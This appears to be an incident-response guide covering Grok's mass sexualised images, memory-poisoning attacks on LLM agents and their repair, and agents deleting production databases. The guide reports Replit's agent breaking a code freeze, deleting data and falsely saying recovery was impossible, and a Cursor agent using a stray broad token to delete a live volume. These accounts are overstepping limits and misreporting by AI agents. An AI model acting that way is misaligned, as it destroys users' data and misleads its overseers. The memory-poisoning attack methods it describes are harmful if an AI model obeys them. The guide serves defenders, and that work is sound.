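Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. By their conservative estimate, at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million (about 200,000 a day), were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images of men,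 women or children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Later accounts sometimes treat that figure as a minimum, but chance variation in the sample alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

The number of Grok images rose about fourteenfold, and a simple volume alarm would have caught the increase on the first day. On 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X the same day.

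X restricted the feature in two steps:

- On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's account on X to paying users. The separate Grok app still made images for people without a subscription, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the next day.
- On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also promised further blocks in countries where such images are illegal.

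According to Conger and colleagues, the paywall sharply reduced the number of public images, but anyone who paid could still make them. After the second step, Grok did not respond to most requests for bikinis on X but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its app and website still made sexual images in private.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a Reuters test of the chatbot. Nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so an effective block was technically possible.

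The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of a fix. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* includes Reuters' comment that it could not tell whether the model, the policy or randomness explained the drop. The restrictions reduced public distribution but did not stop Grok from producing the images. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after the announcement, but a retest would have been a better basis for that decision.

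### What regulators did

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. None of these steps required X to prove that a fix worked.

On 26 March a Dutch court banned xAI from generating and distributing sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok's functions while people could exploit them to make illegal images. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, both companies also had to send Offlimits, the Dutch centre on online abuse that had sued them, a written explanation of how they had complied. The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The judge doubted that xAI's measures had gone far enough, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens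 xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*.

The larger investigations have been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its update of 14 October, though the regulator had by then narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. The possible fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She doubts that new rules, such as the EU ban on "nudification" tools that took effect that week, will help more than firm enforcement of the existing ones. Regulators may take a year or more, so containment in the first days depends on the operator's own staff.

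### The operator's procedure

The order below follows from what went wrong with Grok.

1. Disable the feature everywhere. The team turns off the editing of photos of people on the servers that produce the images, so that the change covers the social network, the app, the website and any outside software that uses the model. A paywall is no substitute. If engineers cannot separate photos of people from other pictures, they switch off all image editing until they can.

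2. Remove the images and fingerprint them. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, which lets software recognise a copy without anyone looking at it again. An exact hash fails if someone crops or resizes the image, so the team also needs a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes. Grok published from its own account, which means that X could search for the images itself instead of waiting for each victim to find one.

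3. Preserve evidence lawfully. The useful records are the request, the account that made it, the time, the model version and the fingerprint. Staff should not pass the images around in chats or tickets. Sexualised images of children need separate handling, because copying or even keeping them can be a crime. In the United States, a provider has to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the reported material securely, and lawyers should settle who may open it before an incident.

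4. Support the people shown. They need a form that works without an account, a person who answers, and a clear statement of what the operator has removed. They shouldn't have to prove that an image is fake. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in advice that Hays Post (2026) reprinted, points victims to StopNCII.org, a service that computes a fingerprint on the victim's own device and shares only the code with participating platforms.

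5. Retest before restoring anything. Reuters' method is a good model because the reporters used their own photos and asked for no nudity. The operator should run the same requests on every route to the model, reword them, and try near neighbours of the banned result, as the leotards showed. It should fix the number of tests and the acceptable failure rate in advance. Tests that concern images of children need legal advice first, since producing such an image can itself be an offence.

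### The 48-hour removal duty

President Trump signed the US Take It Down Act in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, it has required covered platforms to give people a way to report intimate images shared without their consent, including deepfakes, and to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also remove known identical copies, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes covered platforms broadly as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content. People who post the images can face criminal penalties, and platforms risk civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

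The 48-hour deadline starts when a platform receives a valid request, so the platform needs to record when each request arrives. In its guidance to businesses, the FTC suggests numbering each request and sending the victim updates. A platform that receives a valid request on Friday at 18:00 has until Sunday at 18:00, so it needs staff working over the weekend.

The law would have been of limited use in the Grok incident even if it had applied in January. At 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, about 400,000 more could have appeared before the deadline for the first removal request. Many of the images also showed people in bikinis, but the Act is aimed at nudity and explicit sexual content, so an operator that removed only what it covers would leave much of the harm in place. Removal on request suits a single uploaded image, but when a product keeps generating new ones, the operator has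 to stop that first.

The FTC began enforcement with warnings, sending reminders to large platforms, including X, before the removal duty took effect, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, on the day the duty took effect, and then wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools and appeared to have no removal process. These letters are not formal findings of a violation. In September the FTC published instructions for reporting a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline. Victims should save the confirmation of their request, because without a record of when they made it, they may struggle to show that the platform was late.

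## From 2024: poisoned memory, from quarantine to repair

An AI agent with persistent memory can read an attacker's text in one conversation and still follow it weeks later. The support desk's agent, for example, would keep following the planted note that a certain customer's requests need no identity check. Researchers demonstrated this kind of memory poisoning in 2024 on ChatGPT and on experimental agents. Knowledge of how to repair a poisoned memory comes mainly from experiments published in 2026 rather than from real incidents.

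### How a planted record outlives the conversation

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an agent's memory is stored separately, usually in a database or a folder of text files. During a session, the agent or a background program saves information worth keeping. Many systems also save an embedding of each record, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks something in a later session, the software looks for records whose embeddings resemble that of the request and adds their text to the model's input. The planted sentence then appears among the agent's own notes, often with nothing to show that it came from a stranger.

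Ending the session does not change this store, and Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that the usual repairs don't either. A team can patch the faulty component, rotate the credentials and restart the agent, but the agent will retrieve the same record and act on it again.

Replacing the model doesn't remove the record either, because the new model reads from the same store. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six current models as a back-office assistant and planted false details in documents that the assistant read. With no defence, the planted details later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. Most of that difference came from what the models saved. Once a false detail was in memory, the models usually acted on it. Motwani did not swap models between saving and acting, but the result suggests that a more cautious replacement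 would mainly keep new false details out of memory.

A single bad record can also produce others. Memory systems regularly merge or summarize related records, and a summary can repeat a false claim without its original wording or source. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which content gets into an agent's memory, so a responder who has closed one can't assume the others are clean.

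Sometimes the agent causes part of the damage by saving information incorrectly. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which, on 30 May, an agent reads a supplier document containing an attacker's payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instruction without the end date. On 13 July, 44 days after saving it, the agent sends a payment to an obsolete account. By then, the document may no longer be available.

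### The first demonstrations

AgentPoison (Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could add a few records to an agent's memory. The researchers designed the records so that the agent would retrieve them when a request contained a chosen trigger. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. With no defence, the attack succeeded from start to finish in every test with GPT-5.4-mini and in 62.5% of tests with Claude Haiku 4.5.

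The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could poison ChatGPT's memory without access to the memory store. According to his own account, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he told OpenAI in May 2024 that prompt injection could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send the user's data to an outside server, in later chats as well. OpenAI fixed that leak in September. Futurism quotes Rehberger's warning that the fix only stopped data from being sent out, and that a website or document could still plant memories. Users who installed the update therefore still had to find and delete any planted memories.

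MINJA, an attack by Shen Dong and colleagues (2025), needed only ordinary questions to make the agent write the harmful records itself. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes how a hospital clinician could ask for one patient's records and get another's. When Liu and colleagues repeated MINJA on the hospital agent, it succeeded in 90.7% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 62.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. ChatGPT was also still vulnerable in *ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by the security company Radware. Instructions in a shared file entered ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then carried them out before answering each question.

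Ordinary businesses now try to influence AI assistants' memories too. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation. The links often sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many memories changed, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. The finding still matters to responders because a biased recommendation about a supplier looks like ordinary advice and will not set off an alarm.

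### The procedure, in order

Suppose a supervisor notices that the support agent changed a customer's address without an identity check, and sees in the log that the agent relied on a saved note.

1. Pause memory writes. The team switches off new notes and also the background programs that merge, summarise and expire records. These can run often. In memorywire, an open-source format and toolkit for agent memory, one such program runs every 60 seconds by default, so it could alter or remove evidence while the team is still discussing the incident. The team also stops the agent from reading memory until it has isolated the suspect records. The agent can meanwhile answer questions from the help pages and the customer's current ticket.

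2. Copy the store. The copy should include each record's time, source, session and links to other records, as well as records that the system has marked as deleted. The team also stops the backup system from overwriting old snapshots. Chen and colleagues tested four memory systems that kept the same planted rule in different forms, among them a text file, a database row and a structured note, so exporting the text alone may leave out what an investigator needs.

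3. Quarantine the suspect records. This means keeping them for study while preventing their use. It is safer than deletion, because the team may have picked the wrong records and will need the right ones to trace what followed. The suspect group should start wide, for example with every record from the malicious ticket and every record the agent read before the bad action.

4. Date the first bad write. The first bad action may have come much later, and this date decides which snapshots the team can trust. Microsoft suggests searching email, chat messages and clicked links for assistant addresses whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows that someone received or clicked the link, but only the memory store can show whether it left a record.

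5. Trace the records and actions derived from the poison. The team follows the links forward from each bad record to summaries, merged records, answers and tool calls. Where links are missing, it can search for a distinctive detail, such as an account number, and review everything the agent wrote in the affected sessions. It passes the list of actions to whoever can correct them in outside systems, since cleaning the memory does not recall a parcel.

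6. Repair the store. The main choices are a full reset, a return to a snapshot, deletion by source and dependency-guided repair.

7. Test whether the fault returns. The team loads the repaired store into a fresh session, repeats the request that failed, and tries other wordings. It then runs the merging program once and tests again, because a leftover fragment can end up in a new summary. It also asks about facts that should have survived. If everything holds, the agent gets its reading access back first and its writing access later. By then, the malicious ticket must be out of the search index, or the agent may read it and save the same note again.

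Dating and tracing are harder when no single record looks harmful. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases of three kinds: a single false record, a false claim split across several plausible records, and a record that stays harmless until a certain situation arises. A split claim might consist of three notes saying that a company has two software environments, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain address. Only the address is false, and it does harm only when the agent retrieves the notes together. Checks made as records were written stopped many of the single false records but often failed against the other two kinds. A responder who finds one odd record should therefore review everything from the same source, including notes that seem true, and test the repaired store with requests like the one that triggered the fault.

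### Checking that quarantine works

Many memory systems can mark a record as revoked while keeping it for the history, which could serve as a form of quarantine. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. In each of nine scenarios, they gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. One old policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. The researchers then asked an ordinary question, passed the retrieved records to an agent, and recorded whether it chose the safe or the unsafe action. They repeated this ten times with each of nine models.

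Two of the systems returned the revoked policy together with its replacement, and ranked the revoked one first. With those systems, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). One of the two, mem0, hides expired records by default, but the researchers deliberately turned that setting off, so the result shows how much can depend on one setting rather than how mem0 normally behaves. Another system, Zep, returned revoked policies without marking them as revoked, so an application could not have filtered them out.

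The researchers also compared remedies on the two systems that returned both policies:

| Remedy | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Blocking actions that conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Keeping revoked records out of the search | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the model could not identify which of the two policies had been superseded. The action filter did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a company would not normally have ready.

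These records were a company's own outdated rules, not an attacker's text, but a quarantined record depends on the same mechanism. The safest method is to move suspect records into a separate store that the agent has no credentials for. If the team has to rely on marking records instead, it should query the agent's memory with an ordinary question about the subject and check that the marked record does not come back.

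In an early version of their filter, Shen and colleagues wrongly assumed that the order of search results showed which of two conflicting records was newer. On a system without dates, the filter hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. When a team cannot establish which record is newer, it should withhold both until a person has checked them.

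### Four ways to repair the store

The methods differ in how many good records they remove and how many bad ones they miss. As an invented example, suppose the support agent's memory holds 1,000 records. Several malicious tickets left 12 poisoned records, and the agent derived another 40 from them. Of those 40, 30 are wrong and 10 are still correct because the customer database also supports them. The memory then contains 42 bad records and 958 good ones.

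The latest snapshot, taken nine days ago, contains 800 good records, three poisoned records and four wrong records derived from the poisoned ones. It predates the poisoned record that the supervisor found, which is six days old, but tracing shows that those three were the first to arrive, eleven days ago.

| Method | Good records lost | Bad records left |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 958 | 0 |
| Return to the nine-day-old snapshot | 158 | 7 |
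| Deletion by source | 21 | 14 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 0 | 4 |

A full reset empties the store and is the only method here that needs no investigation first. It's reasonable if the memory holds only small conveniences, such as a preferred greeting. At the support desk, it would also erase notes about disabilities, open complaints and agreed exceptions, which staff would have to collect again.

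Restoring the snapshot loses everything the agent learned in the past nine days and brings back the seven bad records it already contained. It can also bring back data that a customer has since had erased, so the team has to repeat those deletions. A snapshot from before the first bad write would contain no poison, but restoring it would lose at least eleven days of good records.

Deletion by source removes every record labelled as coming from the malicious tickets. In this example, it removes ten of the 12 poisoned records. The other two carry a staff member's name, because a colleague pasted the attacker's text into a note that also contains a true fact. It also removes 18 of the 30 wrong derived records, but misses the 12 that lost their source label when the agent summarised them. Six correct derived records are deleted too, along with 15 good notes that the agent wrote in the same sessions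 and labelled with the same source. The team has to select by ticket or sender, because most of what a support desk knows comes from customers and deleting everything from outside the company would be close to a full reset.

Dependency-guided repair starts from the bad records, follows the links to everything derived from them, and keeps a derived record if sound evidence also supports it. In the example, it deletes the 12 poisoned records and 26 of the wrong derived ones. It leaves four wrong derived records because each also cites a sound source, even though that source supports only part of the record. This good result depends on the generous assumptions that the team has already identified all 12 poisoned records and that the system has recorded every link. The repair also deletes the two true facts mixed in with the attacker's text, unless someone copies them out first.

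A team can combine these methods. The agent wrote 193 records after the snapshot. At a minute each, one person could check them in a little over three hours. They could then add the good ones back to the restored snapshot and remove the seven bad records that tracing found there. This is slower than any automatic method, but it would probably give the best result for a store of this size. A million records would take too long to check by hand, so the company would need reliable links.

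### Deleting by source or by content

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven automatic ways of cleaning a poisoned store. The test, PurgeBench, adds 30 harmful records of five kinds to an agent's memory and scores the result as follows:

Recovery score = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison coming back

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so both doing nothing and wiping the store score zero. In the support-desk example, deletion by source removes 28 of 42 bad records (67%) and keeps 937 of 958 good ones (98%). If none of the poison came back, this method would score about 0.79. But the score counts all records equally, and one of the 14 remaining bad records could be the note about skipping identity checks.

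Deleting records from untrusted sources was the best of the seven methods, with a score of 0.64. Programs that scanned for suspicious content scored 0.036, only slightly better than doing nothing. They searched for typical signs of prompt injection and for leaked passwords, but the planted records were plausible false statements. A false claim about a customer's identity check has the same form as a true one, so a scan that raises no alarms is very weak evidence that a memory store is clean.

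Every automatic method failed when a harmful instruction was part of an otherwise true record from a trusted source, because removing the instruction also removed the true information. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets aside trusted records that seem to contain instructions so that a person can delete the instruction and keep the rest, which takes a minute or two per record. The tool can also list its planned changes before making them, and its deletions are reversible by default.

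Munirathinam also wrote PurgeBench, and 30 planted records are a small test. But the gap between 0.64 and 0.036 is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain which approach did better. Deletion by source still depends on correct labels, and an attacker can avoid it by getting a trusted employee to paste in the text.

Liu and colleagues designed DREAM, which reduces a suspect record's influence instead of deleting it. DREAM adds a little random noise to each record's embedding, then measures how much the record changes and how well it still stands out from the average record. Records with unusually low scores become suspects. When choosing what to read, the agent multiplies each record's similarity to the request by a weight between 0 and 1. Over repeated rounds, the weights of suspect records shrink towards zero, while those of stable and useful records recover.

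On the hospital agent with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2.1% and MINJA's from 90.7% to 1.6%. The share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly also rose, from 71% to 85% in the AgentPoison test. On a general question-answering agent with the same model, MINJA still succeeded in 12% of cases despite DREAM, while a language model that checked the records stopped every attack.

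DREAM has weaknesses that matter during an incident. Its suspicion score is the sum of three terms. Removing one of them raised AgentPoison's success rate from 2% to 77%, but removing that term together with another left it at 2%, which suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings. DREAM can also suppress good records. With the settings that worked best on the hospital agent, a record that is not suspect but has no history of being useful loses about a third of its weight in each round, so a note about a customer's rare medical need could disappear from the agent's view. DREAM also doesn't trace derived records or past actions. A low score is a good reason to look at a record, but the team still needs the rest of the procedure.

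### Whether the fault comes back

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built and tested dependency-guided repair. While the agent works, the software records which memories, tool results and user requests each step relied on. After a failure, their program follows these links forward from the faulty memories. A later step counts as affected only if links connect it to a faulty memory. The program then keeps any affected step that also rests on sound evidence, deletes the faulty memories, isolates unsupported records derived from them, and repeats only the steps that the final answer needs.

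The researchers created 150 cases in shopping, travel booking and customer support. In each, they added a faulty memory that changed the agent's answer. Some memories were poisoned, some were out of date, some belonged to another user, and some were summaries that had drifted from the facts. A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. For the recovered cases, the researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh system and repeated the last request. Recurrence is the share of recovered cases in which the answer was wrong again.

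Dependency-guided repair recovered 85.3% of cases, against 77.3% when a language model acted as a judge and decided what to repair. But the fault recurred in 26.6% of the recovered cases, against 12.1% with the judge. Because recurrence covers only recovered cases, the two percentages have to be combined to show how many repairs lasted:

| Method | Recovered, of 150 | Wrong again later | Still correct | Model calls per case |
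|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory reset | 61 | 12 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Language model as judge | 116 | 14 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 | 34 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided repair, repeating nearly all steps | 126 | 9 | 117 | 24.0 |

The language model did slightly better at producing lasting repairs than the standard form of dependency-guided repair, and repeating nearly all the steps did best. Repeating them reduced recurrence to 7.1% but needed about four times as many model calls. This might be too expensive for a service that corrects small errors all day. During an incident, 24 calls for each failed task cost little compared with a second failure, so repeating nearly all the steps is the better choice. If the steps include real payments or emails, the team has to repeat them in a test copy.

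The full reset removed all the faulty memories, but the agent answered correctly in only 41% of cases because many of the tasks needed facts that the reset had erased.

Recurrence was concentrated in out-of-date memories, 78.1% of which caused the same error again. In a separate test of 50 cases of memory poisoning, most involving several poisoned memories at once, the recovery rate was 68% and the recurrence rate only 5.9%. Repairs to poisoned memory may therefore be more durable than the main figures suggest, though this test was small and used different tasks.

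The study barely tests how the program would handle records like the 40 derived ones in the support-desk example. In the main test, the program examined 143 derived memories, judged that 141 had sound support, and isolated none. The rule is lenient because a record needs only one sound source, even if that source supports only part of it. The researchers also told the program which memories were faulty, ran each test once, and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A real team has to find the faulty memories first, and will get worse results if it misses any.

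### Good records lost in the repair

Chen and colleagues tracked 310 planted memories from when they were written to when repair was attempted. They tested these memories on 24 combinations of a language model, a memory system and an agent harness, which is the software that runs the model's tools and sessions. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%.

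For the repair, they gave each agent the same neutral request, which did not mention the planted text, and compared the memory before and after. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases, but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. So in roughly three cases out of ten, they dealt with the poison but lost something the user needed. A team that tests only for the attacker's text would count these cases as successes, so the last step of the procedure also checks facts that should have survived.

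The best combination repaired 93.3% of cases and the worst 21.2%, although both used the same memory system, A-MEM, with different models and harnesses. A company therefore cannot rely on a memory product's general reputation. It can instead plant a harmless false record in a test copy of its own system, ask for a repair, and count what disappears.

Each case ran only once per combination, and most results were judged by a language model that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Neither limitation could easily explain a range from 21% to 93%. The study tested agents that cleaned their own memory without being told what was wrong. A response team with a copy of the memory store and a list of suspect records should do better, and has good reason to do the cleanup itself.

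### What provenance costs in normal service

Deletion by source and dependency-guided repair both need provenance that the system recorded before the incident. At the end of each of Motwani's tests, the software withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. When the agent's notes had no source labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items it had saved stayed in memory, depending on the model; when the notes had labels, none did. Motwani did not count how many good notes were also deleted. Because the labels covered whole sessions, deletion would also have removed any true fact from the same session as a malicious document.

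The experiment also measured how much such labels hinder a model's work when nobody is attacking. Each model worked through 60 invented sessions of back-office requests, such as paying a supplier's invoice. Motwani repeated this with five variations, for a total of 150 planted items per model, and compared three arrangements: no defence, labels that the model could see, and labels with rules that the software enforced. Under the rules, a memory from an outside document could not start a payment or send data until the user had confirmed it.

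Visible labels reduced the success of planted items to 1% or less on four of the six models, but only to 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama 4 Maverick. When the software enforced the rule, no planted item succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, 5% succeeded, all because the simulated user approved a false detail, which it did one time in ten. When the user approved half of the false details, 15% of planted items succeeded. A company that changes models can't know in advance how the new one will treat a label, so it should have the software enforce the rule.

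When there was no attacker, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the agent completed correctly on its own to 86% for every model, a drop of 3 to 14 percentage points. The drop came from legitimate facts that had arrived in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. Each fact needed one exchange with the user, after which the system treated it as the user's own statement. The extra work therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how many requests it handles.

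Labels without enforcement disrupted the cautious models more. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed only 70% to 75% of requests on their own. When the software merged a user's answer with an outside note on the same subject, the merged record took the outside note's label and expiry date, so the model asked the user again. About half of Gemini's exchanges with the user were about something the user had already answered. The remedy is to keep trusted and untrusted records separate when merging, which also makes later repair easier because fewer records mix the two.

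The attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always gave the right answer when the agent asked an open question. A real employee might look up a supplier's bank account in the same email the attacker used to plant the false one. Employees should therefore confirm payment details by calling a known number, as in a suspected deepfake fraud.

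## From July 2025: agents that delete or change things without an attacker

An agent with a clean memory can still destroy a company's data if it acts on a wrong assumption and has permission to delete things. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. In two of the best-known cases, an agent deleted a production database, the live data that customers depend on. Both companies recovered their data, though misleading information had at first suggested it was gone.

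### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to his posts, on 17 July the agent erased the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

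The agent had direct access to the live data because, according to SaaStr, the development version of the app used the same database as the live one. Lemkin had not expected this. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, including eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count, and no software enforced it. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes a message in which the agent confirmed that it had run a database command without asking.

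Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned to the project after a break. The posts in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) record his discovery but not how long the data had been missing.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with recovering the data, while Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin. The accounts differ because Lemkin, according to his own post, used a function that Replit had already built. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described it as a one-click restore and blamed the agent's false answer on its lack of access to internal documentation. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public documentation already said a rollback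 includes database changes.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. Neon, which supplied databases to Replit, describes a database history that typically goes back up to seven days. If that limit applied to Lemkin's app, he had about a week to find out that the agent was wrong.

Replit then began separating development databases from production ones, and its documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. It also announced a planning mode that lets the agent discuss changes without making them. The separation is the stronger fix because it works even when a user forgets to switch modes. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze, and the agent had broken another freeze on 20 July.

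### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

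The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the Railway account. Crane writes that all Railway tokens have this power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion.

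Railway's API, the interface that programs use, carried out the deletion immediately and without confirmation. Its dashboard would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours.

Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post. PocketOS's regular backups were on the deleted volume, so Crane restored the newest other copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

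Railway did have another copy. It keeps disaster backups at a separate site for all customers, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in PocketOS's account. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once they were in contact on Sunday. The article also repeats Crane's statement that three months of reservations were lost, which Crane wrote on Saturday, before the recovery. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back.

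Most of the delay therefore came from finding someone at Railway who knew about the disaster backups and could use them. Asking the ordinary support staff might not have helped. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A customer who gets such an answer should ask specifically about the provider's own disaster backups.

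On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that users would now also have 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API. If this had already been in place, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself on Friday afternoon.

Other companies have fared worse. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of editing work on a production server.

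### Getting deleted data back

The first task is to protect any remaining copies. The team stops the agent and blocks other programs, including any that delete old backups, from writing to the affected storage. It then asks the provider, through an emergency contact, which copies exist, where they are and when they expire.

Meanwhile, the team should rely on the provider's documentation and records rather than the agent's account of the damage. Both agents produced long admissions of fault after the deletions, and Replit's agent also gave false information about recovery. A language model writes such explanations in response to questions, so they may not match what happened.

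The team restores the backup into a new database instead of overwriting the damaged one. It compares the number of records with the last known total, looks at the newest entries, and checks a sample against another source, such as card payments. The team can't rely on the total alone because some records may be fake. Replit's agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Finally, the team adds legitimate changes made since the backup and reconciles the restored data with outside systems. After Crane restored the three-month-old copy, the payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the database. When a better backup turns up later, as it did for PocketOS, the team has to keep the bookings staff entered in the meantime.

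### Six ways to stop an agent

Nobody can interrupt a nine-second deletion, but many agents do damage over a longer series of actions. Suppose the support desk's agent is mixing up customers with similar names and overwriting 400 addresses an hour. It has started two sub-agents to work on parts of the task. Another 250 changes are queued, and a scheduled task restarts the agent at 2:00 every night.

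The company can stop the agent in six ways, from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Stop | What it prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval | The chosen actions, until a person agrees to them | Actions already approved; queued jobs, sub-agents and scheduled tasks that bypass the approval check |
| Make tools read-only | Changes through those tools | Reading; changes by another route; queued jobs that a different program carries out |
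| Disable one tool | New uses of that tool | Other tools with the same effect; jobs the tool has already submitted |
| Pause the queue | Queued jobs that have not started | The job in progress; direct tool calls; sub-agents; scheduled tasks, which may add more jobs |
| Suspend the agent's identity | New requests under that identity | Sub-agents, queued jobs and scheduled tasks that use other identities; sessions that other systems do not recheck |
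| End the process | Further steps by that running program | Queued jobs; sub-agents running elsewhere; scheduled tasks, which may restart the agent |

In this example, the team should first make the editing tool read-only and pause the queue, which prevents most new damage but still lets the agent answer questions. If changes continue, the team should suspend the identities of the agent and both sub-agents, for instance by cancelling their keys. It should also turn off the 2:00 task. It should end the processes last, after saving the agent's conversation and plan, which can be lost when a process ends.

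The team then watches the customer database for new changes under any identity. If addresses are still changing, one of the routes in the last column is open. The team should also empty or review the queue before restarting it. Otherwise the 250 waiting changes will go through as soon as service resumes.

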